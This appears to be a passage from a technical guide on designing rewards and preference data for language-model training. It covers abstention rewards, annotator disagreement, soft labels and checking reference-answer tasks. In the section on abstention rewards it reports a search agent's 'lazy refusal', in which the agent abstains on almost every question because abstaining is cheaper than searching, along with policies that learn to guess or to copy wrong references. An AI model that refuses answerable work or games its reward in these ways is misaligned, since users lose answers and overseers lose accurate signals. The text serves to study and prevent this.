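If the policy can't distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, s is the share of unanswerable questions in the training data. At s = 0.1, the policy should abstain only when p is below 0.11. This threshold is about 0.01 at s = 0.01 and 0.43 at s = 0.3. At s = 0.5 it reaches 1, so the policy should abstain unless it is certain.

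This may help explain the smallest model's results. It solved about 70% of the problems on one standard maths test, so with a 10% share it had little reason to abstain until it could recognise the rewritten problems. At 30%, abstaining was worthwhile on problems it would probably get wrong. It would then have abstained more often during training and had more chances to learn which problems were unanswerable.

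If the policy can recognise an answerable question, s is close to zero, and so is the limit on p. The reward then favours guessing on even the hardest answerable problem. The policy learns to notice missing conditions but not to abstain when it can't solve a problem. A developer who wants both behaviours could also give a reward r for abstaining on answerable questions, which raises the limit to r + s/(1 − s). With r = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the policy should abstain when p is below 0.41.

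### How a small reward can lead to blanket abstention

Even a small reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain on almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter search agent, which answers questions by repeatedly searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and an abstention earned a fixed amount. With no reward for abstaining, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 1.7% of test questions and got 49.3% right. With a reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% and got essentially none right.

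The threshold rule doesn't predict this, because an agent that can answer half the questions should rarely abstain for a reward of 0.05. The researchers blame "lazy refusal", in which the agent abstains because that takes much less work than a multi-step search. GRPO probably makes the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight responses are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward was 0.05 or 1. GRPO will therefore strongly reinforce abstention in an agent that seldom finds the right answer early in training. Once the agent abstains in every response to every question, all its responses get the same reward and it has nothing to learn from.

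First training the agent on 5,000 example searches prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues also tried setting the reward for abstaining separately for each question, as 1 − p^γ. Here p is the success rate on that question of an earlier agent that never abstained, with a minimum of 0.05, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question that the earlier agent got right half the time and 0.45 on one that it almost never got right. They also reduced the reward when the agent abstained more often than expected during training, and raised it when the agent abstained less often.

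| Reward for abstaining, after example searches | Abstained | Correct, all questions | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.20 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Set for each question, γ = 0.2 | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

The separate rewards gave better results than the fixed one on both measures of accuracy, although the researchers tested only one model.

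The effect of adding unanswerable questions also depended on the agent's starting point. When these questions made up 30% of the training data, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. An agent that had first learned from example searches abstained on only 1.8%. A developer can therefore start with a small trial at 10%, the proportion that worked for most of the models in the hallucination tax experiment, but should track the abstention rate on answerable questions from the first steps of training.

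### Rewards for naming the missing information

"I don't know" is an easy response to learn because it is the same for every question, but it gives the user little help. For the train problem, a response that identifies the speed as missing is more useful, and it is better evidence that the policy detected the missing information.

Liang and colleagues therefore reward abstention and explanation separately. On an unanswerable question, a response earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. For example, if a problem asks for x² + y but never defines y, the response has to say that y is undefined. A small language model compares the explanation with a stored reference. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

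Using s and p as before, and leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, the policy should abstain and name the missing information when

s > (1 − s)(1 + p)

If the policy can't name the missing information, the left side is only 0.3s. For p = 0.5, a policy should abstain when s is above 0.60 if it can name the missing information, and only above 0.83 if it can't. Under the reward in the hallucination tax experiment, the threshold is 0.33. The new reward therefore discourages vague abstentions, but it also gives a higher reward to a wrong answer than to an abstention whenever the question is answerable.

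Training started from a 3-billion-parameter model, which was fine-tuned on 4,600 example responses and then trained with GRPO on a set of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. The table includes versions that leave out one part of the method.

| Version | Correct, answerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Also named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
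| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No example responses | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The policy learned to name the missing information mostly from the example responses. Without them, it abstained almost as often but rarely gave the right reason. Rewarding the policy for naming this information added only about five percentage points. A developer with a limited budget should therefore write good example responses before building a system to check explanations.

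The researchers say the method preserves performance on answerable questions, and accuracy on them did rise compared with the starting model. But training without unanswerable questions raised accuracy by 10 points more than the full method did, and the full method abstained on a fifth of the answerable questions. This is a large loss for a general assistant, though it may be acceptable where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

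### Building unanswerable questions and their answerable twins

An unanswerable question is most useful together with an answerable twin that differs only in the deciding information. For the train problem, the twin adds "at a steady 60 miles per hour". A policy that has learned to abstain on any problem about trains, or on any oddly worded problem, will get one of the two wrong. A developer can build such pairs as follows:

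1. Start with a problem whose answer is known, and remove or change one condition.
2. Record the change. It shows annotators what is missing and serves as the reference for checking explanations.
3. Test whether the answer really depends on the change. For a missing condition, find two possible values that give different answers: the train travels 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and 100 miles at 50. For a contradiction, identify the statements that can't all be true.
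4. Have a strong model attempt the problem several times. If it keeps reaching the same answer, ask a person to check whether the problem is still answerable or the model is making the same assumption each time.
5. For some problems, add a version that lacks only an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the train. The right answer should still win there, so the policy can't treat every deletion as a reason to abstain.
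6. Keep all versions of a problem together in either the training data or the test data.

The third step would catch many of the rewrites that fail to make a problem unanswerable. If a triangle problem gives two angles and the length of a side and asks for the third angle, it can still be solved after the length is deleted. A problem with missing information can also have a partial answer. In the train problem, the distance in miles is twice the speed in miles per hour, so a response that gives this formula is better than one that only says the speed is missing.

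### Which responses to pair and which should win

None of these experiments trained on comparisons, but their rewards suggest how to label them.

| Prompt | Preferred response | Other response |
|---|---|---|
| No speed | "The distance depends on the speed, which the problem doesn't give." | "120 miles" |
| No speed | "The distance depends on the speed, which the problem doesn't give." | "I don't know." |
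| No speed | "I don't know." | "120 miles" |
| 60 miles per hour | "120 miles" | "The distance depends on the speed, which the problem doesn't give." |
| 60 miles per hour | "120 miles" | "100 miles" |

The first and fourth rows contain the same two responses, but the winner changes with the prompt. A reward model that ignores the prompt can get only one of these comparisons right. Without the fourth row, a reward model could fit the data by giving high scores to any mention of missing information, and the policy might then learn to abstain on every prompt. The developer should include about as many comparisons where an abstention loses as where it wins. The invented answers should come from the policy, so that training corrects mistakes the policy makes.

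Annotators also need to know which condition the developer removed. An annotator who assumes a typical speed may accept "120 miles" without noticing that the question doesn't give one, especially if the response sets out its calculation neatly.

The hardest choice is between a wrong answer and an abstention on an answerable question. Suppose the reward model can recognise right answers and the policy knows that the question is answerable. Write d₁ for the amount by which a right answer outscores an abstention, and d₂ for the amount by which an abstention outscores a wrong answer. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the policy should abstain when (1 − p)d₂ > p·d₁, so when

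p < d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

If annotators treat wrong answers and abstentions as ties, both get the same reward, so guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining, as it does under the reward of Shi and colleagues. If they prefer abstentions to wrong answers as consistently as they prefer right answers to abstentions, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Raising that threshold to 75% requires the reward gap between abstentions and wrong answers to be three times the gap between right answers and abstentions. For example, if right answers beat abstentions in 70% of comparisons, abstentions must beat wrong answers in about 93%. Labels that record only the winner of each pair can't capture this difference, so the developer needs soft labels or a separate reward for abstaining.

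The wording of an abstention also matters. If a problem is difficult but answerable, "I couldn't solve this" may be an honest response, but "the problem doesn't give enough information" is false. Annotators should treat the second response as a factual error, even if they would accept the first.

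## Finding indeterminate comparisons and deciding what to do with them

A single label looks the same whether or not the comparison was determinate, so a developer has to collect more information from annotators to find the indeterminate comparisons. The developer must then decide whether to repair each one, change its label or leave it out.

### What to collect from annotators

1. Give each comparison to several annotators who work independently, and vary which response comes first. Otherwise a shared habit of picking the first response will look like agreement.
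2. Let annotators answer "equal" or "cannot judge". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tracking how often they choose the second option, because frequent use may mean that the item is ambiguous or the criteria are unclear.
3. Ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that leaves no room for ties.
4. Ask for a one-sentence reason. "Keeps the order, which a log needs" reveals an assumption about the user, while "shorter is nicer to read" reveals a taste.
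5. Show each annotator some comparisons twice, to test whether they give the same answer.

One annotator may use "slightly better" to mean that the difference is small, and another to mean that some people would disagree. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and considered this more reliable than asking for the annotators' own choices. But a forecast of other people's votes doesn't replace the missing context, because annotators who all imagine an event log will predict a large majority for the function that preserves order.

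### How many annotators to use

If a share p of people prefers one response, the probability that n independent annotators all agree is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Annotators | Unanimous when people split 50–50 | Unanimous at 70–30 | Unanimous at 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 82% |
| 3 | 25% | 37% | 73% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 66% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 3% | 35% |

Each extra annotator halves the number of evenly split comparisons that look unanimous, but a larger panel also produces more dissent on clear comparisons. With five annotators, 41% of comparisons with a 90–10 split will have at least one dissenting vote. If the developer flags only comparisons with at least two dissenting votes, the share of 90–10 comparisons flagged falls to 8%, but only 62.5% of even splits are caught.

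Adding annotators won't reveal an assumption that they all share, but their written reasons can, so it's worth reading a sample of the reasons given for unanimous comparisons too.

### Testing consistency with repeated comparisons

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, a task with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each costs $5,000, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250.

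Twenty repeated comparisons are enough to identify an annotator who chooses at random between two responses. That annotator will contradict themselves about ten times, while one who changes their answer 10% of the time will do so about twice. Flagging anyone with six or more contradictions catches 98% of random annotators and wrongly flags about 1% of those with a 10% rate. Twenty repeats are too few to distinguish a 10% rate from a 20% rate, so they are a poor basis for ranking the annotators who pass.

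Anyone may change their mind about two nearly equal responses. The repeated comparisons should therefore include some with an obvious winner, and the developer should compare annotators on similar items. If most annotators reverse themselves on the same comparison, the comparison is probably the cause.

The developer can also ask the same question in different words. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" should get the same answer. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" may get different answers because the second adds a criterion.

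### Do inconsistent labels express preferences?

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine the labels. They place labels on a spectrum, where a label carries a strong signal if the annotator has a stable preference and the task measures it properly. It carries a partial signal if the annotator forms a judgement on the spot, which might change with the wording or with whichever quality stands out. It carries no signal if the annotator has no preference and answers only because the task requires an answer.

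Some of their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers would discard labels like the first annotator's, but they think labels like the second's may still be useful if given less weight.

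In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. Because people rated single prompts, the result doesn't directly measure how often a preference between two responses would change. They also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, which makes flips more likely than in ordinary data.

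To identify inconsistent annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings. They split the annotators at the median of this ratio, repeatedly drew groups of five from each half and from all annotators, and recorded whether most of each group rated each prompt above 50.

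According to an appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) differed from the whole group's when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 (7.3%) differed when only the less consistent half voted. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to be the sum of these two results, or 28 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent annotators flipped only 11.3% of the verdicts. The researchers didn't test a randomly chosen half, so it's unclear how many of these verdicts would have flipped with any half of the annotators.

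A more serious weakness is that the filter doesn't use repeated items. Suppose five prompts on the same theme range from mild to severe. An annotator who rates all of them 85 has no variance within the theme and counts as very consistent. An annotator who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a high variance, although they might give the same ratings next week. The filter may therefore favour people who judge a prompt by its topic over people who pay attention to the details.

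This might also explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. A rater who considers everything on a dangerous topic harmful will have a low variance and a high average. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. Removing one half would change the overall average by only about half as much.

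Better evidence of inconsistency comes from three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. People do contradict themselves, but the filter doesn't isolate those who do it most.

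Li, Mire and colleagues treat the disagreement in their data as information about people's values. Annotators with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated annotators tended to give lower ones. A filter that favours strict annotators could remove some of these differences along with the careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

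### Reward models that predict disagreement

Several labels for every comparison can be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models to predict where annotators would disagree. Their mean-variance model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two responses then has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

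s² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ represents the tendency of annotators to judge similar responses alike. During training, ρ is proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the model until the predicted shares of these labels are close to the shares that annotators gave.

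The variance distinguishes two equally good responses from two that divide people. In both of the following cases, μ_A = μ_B.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| Slight preference for either response | 31% | 35% |
| Significant preference for either response | 0.3% | 45% |

A Bradley–Terry model can only give both pairs a score difference of zero.

To find pairs that divided annotators, Zhang and colleagues compared the difference in means with the standard deviations. For the Bradley–Terry model, they took a small score difference as the sign of division. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agree. Random guessing scores 0.5.

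| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mean-variance | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Prediction of the full spread of 1-to-5 ratings | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The mean-variance model improved detection without becoming less accurate at predicting which response annotators preferred, but with an AUROC of 0.615, detection is still far from reliable. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 comparisons have significant preferences on both sides, the rate in MultiPref, and that detection scores are normally distributed with the same spread for these comparisons as for the rest. To find 55 of the 110, a developer would have to flag about 360 comparisons, about 300 of them false alarms. A random selection of the same size would include about 39 of the 110.

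These models are therefore useful for deciding which comparisons should get extra annotators first, but too weak for deciding which ones to drop. They may do better on the prompts they rank as most divisive. Zhang and colleagues found that for 21 of the 50 WildBench prompts ranked most divisive by the ratings-based model, some responses complied and others refused.

### Five ways to treat a flagged comparison

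| Treatment | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the prompt and relabel | The reasons reveal different assumptions about the user or the task | The added fact may not reflect what real users want |
| Adjudicate: a qualified person decides using evidence or a written rule | Some annotators missed an error, or a rule settles the matter | The adjudicator's taste may become the label |
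| Record a tie | Annotators see no important difference | A tie may conceal a real division |
| Keep a soft label | People still disagree with full context and clear criteria | A small panel gives a rough estimate of the split |
| Drop the comparison | Nobody can supply the missing information or check the claim | The dataset loses difficult cases |

Repairing the comparison by adding the missing context should come first, because the other treatments leave that context out. However, as described earlier, added context decided which response was better in artificial pairs but barely increased human agreement on ordinary requests.

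The best evidence for adjudication is that OpenAI's researchers agreed much more on summaries they had discussed. An adjudicator should record the fact or rule that settled each case and keep the original votes. If no fact or rule settles a comparison, it should get a soft label.

### Training losses for soft labels and ties

Write d for response A's score minus response B's, and z for the share of annotators who prefer A. The loss for a soft label is

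L = −z · ln σ(d) − (1 − z) · ln σ(−d)

This is the loss from the first section with the observed share in place of the true share, so a label of 0.75 leads to a score difference of 1.1 and a label of 0.5 leads to a difference of zero. Liu, Pan and colleagues use the same loss for individual annotators, with labels of 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same".

Finer labels can contain less random variation. If 80% of people prefer A, binary labels (1 for A, 0 for B) average 0.8 with a variance of 0.16. If 60% of labels are instead "better" (1) and 40% are "same" (0.5), the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage and report that finer labels made reward models more accurate in their experiments. Their proof assumes that the labels average to the true share of people who prefer A. This assumption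 can fail if annotators use "slightly better" to describe the strength of their own preference.

Soft labels from small panels are rough. A vote of three to one gives z = 0.75, but the standard error is about 0.22. A unanimous vote gives z = 1, which again pushes the best score difference to infinity. A simple correction adds one imaginary vote for each response. A unanimous vote of four then becomes 5/6, or 0.83, and the best score difference is 1.6.

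Training on every annotator's label separately gives the same average loss as training on an uncorrected soft label, apart from the weight of each comparison and the treatment of ties. Zhang and colleagues' results for individual labels are therefore good evidence about soft labels too. Individual labels made the reward model much less decisive on pairs that divided annotators, but reduced accuracy only from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

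A tie can also be a separate outcome with its own probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Its idea is that judges notice a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α:

P(A beats B) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α)

The loss is the negative logarithm of whichever probability matches the label. A tie pulls the score difference towards zero, and a win widens it in the winner's favour. With α = ln 3, two equally good responses tie half the time.

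Forcing annotators to choose a winner instead of recording a tie makes preferences look weaker than they are, as Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. With α = ln 3 and a true score difference of 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4% and the rest are ties. If annotators resolve the ties at random, A wins 83% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model learns a difference of only 1.6. At this α the error never exceeds 0.51. The order of the responses stays the same, so forced choices alone won't make a reward model prefer the worse response. Liu, Ge and Zhu tested their method only on ties that language models had labelled.

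Chen, Yang and colleagues tested training on ties in translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. Performance fell when they added tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if each had a winner, but not when they used a loss designed for ties. Ties also kept the policy closer to its starting model, because training on a tie doesn't push the policy to change the relative probability of the two responses.

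These ties were between responses of nearly equal measured quality, so the results don't show that a tie is the right label when people strongly disagree. A soft label of 0.5 has a similar problem because it gives the same score difference whether everyone is indifferent or half the annotators object to each response. The developer should store the individual votes even if the current training method can't use them.

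### The evidence for dropping difficult comparisons

Dropping unclear comparisons is common. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3 but trained only on the two strongest. HelpSteer2's public release also excluded comparisons with high disagreement, so it had about 10,000 comparisons, fewer than the 12,000 that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

Several experiments support filtering, at least for DPO. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on a selected 50% of the comparisons beat other methods on three general benchmarks. The method removes comparisons that are hardest for the model, measured by loss on examples held out from training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports better results on almost all benchmarks after removing comparisons where an independent reward model disagreed with the label.

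Difficult comparisons may be indeterminate rather than mislabelled. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports that flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of examples improved performance only slightly. Flipping should have helped a lot if most of those labels were wrong and done harm if most were right, so the small change is what one would expect from indeterminate comparisons. But larger models benefited from more of the difficult examples, which suggests that some labels contained information that smaller models couldn't use.

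The evidence for filtering annotators is weaker. *Users as Annotators* (2025) found that keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the average reward by over 10%. But the users were simulated from a single reward model, so they disagreed only because of inattention or chance, and there were no minority views for the filter to remove.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against dropping comparisons with small differences in quality. In its experiments, DPO does perform worse on such pairs, but they can help if the model instead learns to imitate the preferred response. Imitation suits pairs in which both responses are good, but if annotators are divided over what the user meant, it still teaches the policy only one interpretation.

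### What filtering removes

The main objection to filtering is that disagreement is concentrated in certain kinds of comparisons. Dropping every comparison that divides annotators removes those where they interpreted an underspecified request differently, and a policy could learn from these to ask what the user means. It also removes many disputes about whether to refuse. Training on the remaining data may raise a benchmark score partly because the benchmark contains few such cases, or because its judge favors the same kinds of responses as the filter.

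Filtering by agreement with a majority or a reward model also removes minority views by design. Users will still send the kinds of request that divided annotators, and the reward model will score the responses by extrapolating from comparisons on which people agreed. Soft labels on the divided comparisons would at least train it towards small score differences between such responses.

On the other hand, keeping a poor label doesn't protect anyone's views. If three of four annotators guess what an unclear request means, the majority's choice teaches the policy to guess too. The best solution is often to drop the label and keep the prompt. The developer can then add a clarifying question or an abstention as a new response and collect labels again. Filtering without relabeling is reasonable when annotators were careless or nobody could check the answer.

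Padmakumar and colleagues tried a compromise that keeps every comparison. They had a language model judge each pair ten times and required a larger score difference where its judgements agreed:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) − m )

Here m is 1 if all ten judgements agree and 0 if they split evenly. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation with people's estimates of the split rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The test was small, and ten judgements from one model don't represent the judgements of ten people. The loss also still rewards picking a winner on evenly split pairs, only less strongly.

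### A batch of 1,000 comparisons

The following example uses the rates from MultiPref, where preferences diverged in 39% of comparisons. The outcomes after review are invented.

Ten annotators each label 400 comparisons, so every comparison gets four labels. Each annotator also repeats 20 comparisons, which brings the total to 4,200 labels. One annotator contradicts their own earlier label on 9 of the 20 repeats, including several where one response is obviously better. The developer discards that person's 400 labels and pays someone else to replace them.

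The final labels diverge on 390 comparisons. About 110 of these have significant preferences on both sides, so the developer reviews them first. Of the other 610 comparisons, 550 have a winner and 60 are ties.

A divided comparison can have several causes, but it needs one main treatment. Splitting the 390 comparisons in proportion to the published share of each cause gives these groups.

| Main cause | Comparisons | Treatment and result |
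|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task or unclear level of expertise | 73 | Repair and relabel: 55 get a clear winner, 18 remain divided and get soft labels |
| Errors in a response | 34 | Adjudicate with sources: 30 get a winner, nobody can verify the other 4, which the developer drops |
| Refusals | 109 | Adjudicate by a written policy: 90 get a winner, the policy doesn't cover the other 19, which the developer drops for now |
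| Length, format or taste | 174 | 24 become ties because the reasons mention no important difference, and 150 get soft labels |

The finished batch has 725 comparisons with a winner, 84 ties and 168 soft labels. The developer dropped the other 23. Relabelling the 73 repaired comparisons takes 292 more labels, bringing the total to 4,892. At $0.50 each, the labels cost $2,446, compared with $500 for one label per comparison. Reviewing 390 comparisons and adjudicating 143 cost extra.

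Dropping every divided comparison would have avoided most of the review work, but it would also have removed all 73 unclear requests and all 109 disputes over refusals. If each comparison had received only one label, all 390 would have entered the training data with a winner or a tie and no sign of a problem.

Even four annotators will miss some divided comparisons. If every divided comparison split people evenly, four annotators would catch about 87.5% of them, so in addition to the 390 they found, another 56 would look unanimous. If people split 70 to 30 instead, about 130 would look unanimous. A developer who can't afford four labels for every comparison could start with a random sample of 200. If 39% of the sample is divided, the true share is probably between 32% and 46%, which is precise enough to decide whether the full procedure is worth its cost.

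## Checking tasks that are scored against a reference answer

When several annotators label a comparison, their disagreement can reveal a problem with it. Tasks with a reference answer lack this signal because, if the task is faulty, the program that checks the responses makes the same mistake every time. The mistake also enters any comparisons the developer builds from the results.

### What makes such a task determinate

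A task with a reference answer is determinate if it meets three conditions:

- The task states everything that the check requires.
- Only one answer is right, apart from different ways of writing it.
- The check accepts every correct response and rejects all others.

Each row below breaks at least one of these conditions or lets a guess through.

| Defect | Example | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
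| Several right answers | "Give an example of a prime number above 100", with 101 as the stored answer | To guess which example the author chose |
| Unstated requirement | "Write a function that reverses a string", with tests that call it `flip_text` | To guess or recall the name, or nothing if it never does |
| Guessable answer | A question with four options | That faulty reasoning is fine a quarter of the time |
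| Weak tests | "Sort this list", with tests that contain no repeated items | That a function which deletes repeated items is good enough |
| Narrow matching | The stored answer is 1/2 and the response gives 0.5 | To prefer a notation |
| Wrong stored answer | 17 × 24 = 398 | To reproduce the error |

Suppose that two of eight responses to the first request give 101, five give other primes, and one gives 111, which is 3 × 37. GRPO reinforces the two responses with 101 and discourages the five with other primes as strongly as the wrong one.

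Random checking errors would do less harm than consistent ones. If a check rejects a fraction *a* of correct responses and accepts a fraction *b* of wrong ones, the average score is 1 − *a* for a correct response and *b* for a wrong one. Correct responses still score higher on average as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. But if the only stored reference answer is 101, the check rejects a correct answer of 103 every time, so the error doesn't average out.

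### The cost of wrong reference answers

Earlier researchers had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the data behind one such claim. The supposedly wrong answers were outputs of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected for not matching the stored answers. Using GPT-5 Pro, they found that 9.0% of the items had valid answers missing from the reference. They removed these items and those with equivalent forms that the checker had missed, which together made up 16.4% of the data.

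They then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, whose reference answers were now all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, was 9.0% lower than after training on correct answers, and about the same as when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box. When 10% of the reference answers were wrong, accuracy was about 1.5% lower. When half were wrong, five modified training algorithms failed to make up for the errors.

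The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, because the wrong answers were mistakes it already tended to make. Errors by human authors may match the model's own mistakes less closely, but they also harm training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected items were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than those trained on the originals.

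### How Big-Math selected its problems

Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-MATH*, describe a large-scale attempt to prevent such defects. They started with 643,374 mathematics problems from public datasets and ended with 251,122, including 47,010 that they had rewritten. Every problem had to meet three requirements:

- It has a single correct answer that a program can reliably verify.
- It is open-ended, so a solver can't easily guess the answer.
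- Its answer has a closed form, such as a number or formula, which excludes proofs.

The first filters were specific to each source. In one competition dataset, for example, the researchers removed 625 problems with figures written in drawing code, because a model would probably need to see the picture. These filters left 463,426 problems. The researchers then searched for text patterns and, for most categories, also used a language model to classify each problem.

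| Filter | Problems flagged | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | A guess can earn the reward |
| Several parts | 87,984 | A response may be partly right |
| Proof | 40,509 | Many different proofs can be valid, and checking them is difficult |
| Near-duplicate | 27,952 | Repetition makes the data less varied |
| Yes/no | 5,375 | A guess is right about half the time |
| True/false | 949 | A guess is right about half the time |

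A problem could match more than one filter. The researchers also removed problems with hyperlinks, since the linked page might contain necessary information. Proof problems don't always have to be removed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a program can check a proof written in the formal language Lean. This only works if someone has translated the problem into Lean correctly.

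To measure a filter's accuracy, the researchers inspected 100 problems it had flagged and 100 it had let through. They then added difficult mistakes to the language model's prompt and repeated the process. The filters for guessable questions took five to eight rounds to reach a recall (the share of unsuitable problems caught) above 98%.

Samples of 100 are too small to establish such a high recall. Suppose a filter correctly flags 25% of all problems, about the share flagged as multiple choice, and an inspection finds no unsuitable problems among 100 of the others. As many as 3% of the others could still be unsuitable, so recall could be as low as 92%. Finding none among 1,000 would raise this lower limit to about 99%.

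The filters also removed suitable problems. In Orca-Math, one of the sources, the pattern search flagged about 14,000 more problems as multi-part than the language model did. Albalak and colleagues accept that their filters are stricter than necessary.

### Rewriting multiple-choice questions

Deleting the options from a multiple-choice question can make it indeterminate. "Which of these numbers is prime: 91, 97 or 99?" has one right answer, but "Which number is prime?" has infinitely many. Albalak and colleagues therefore had Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, rewrite the questions in four steps:

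1. Identify the important facts and plan the format of the answer, such as a volume in cubic centimetres.
2. Rewrite the question without options.
3. Judge whether the new question keeps all the information, adds none, makes the answer format clear and can stand alone.
4. Verify that all the expected parts are present.

This produced 88,983 questions. The researchers then had a small model attempt each one eight times and the large model three times. They removed the questions that neither model ever solved and those that the small model solved every time, which left 48,698. The ordinary filters reduced these to 47,010.

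Multiple-choice options can help a solver even when it isn't guessing blindly. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions in the SuperGPQA benchmark. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 57.2%, and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 53.7%. (The drops in the paper's text are smaller, apparently because they use an average that includes other benchmarks.) In one example with ten options, Qwen3-235B worked backwards from the options to the right answer, but made false assumptions when it had to derive the answer without them.

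### Answers with many equivalent forms

Big-Math kept answers simple enough for a simple checker. The Principia Collection, by Aggarwal and colleagues, contains 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Such answers can be written in many forms. The usual tool, math-verify, compares formulas by symbolic rules. It failed to match −4ni with −4in when the imaginary unit i was formatted differently, and it rejected a correct product because the response used m instead of n as the index.

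GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the problems and solved each one eight times. It then judged whether each pair of answers was equivalent. These judgements could contradict one another, for example by matching the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. The researchers used the other answers to correct these contradictions. If at least five of the eight answers were then equivalent, that answer became the reference. Because the same model wrote the problems, solved them and compared the answers, a mistake it makes consistently could go undetected at every step.

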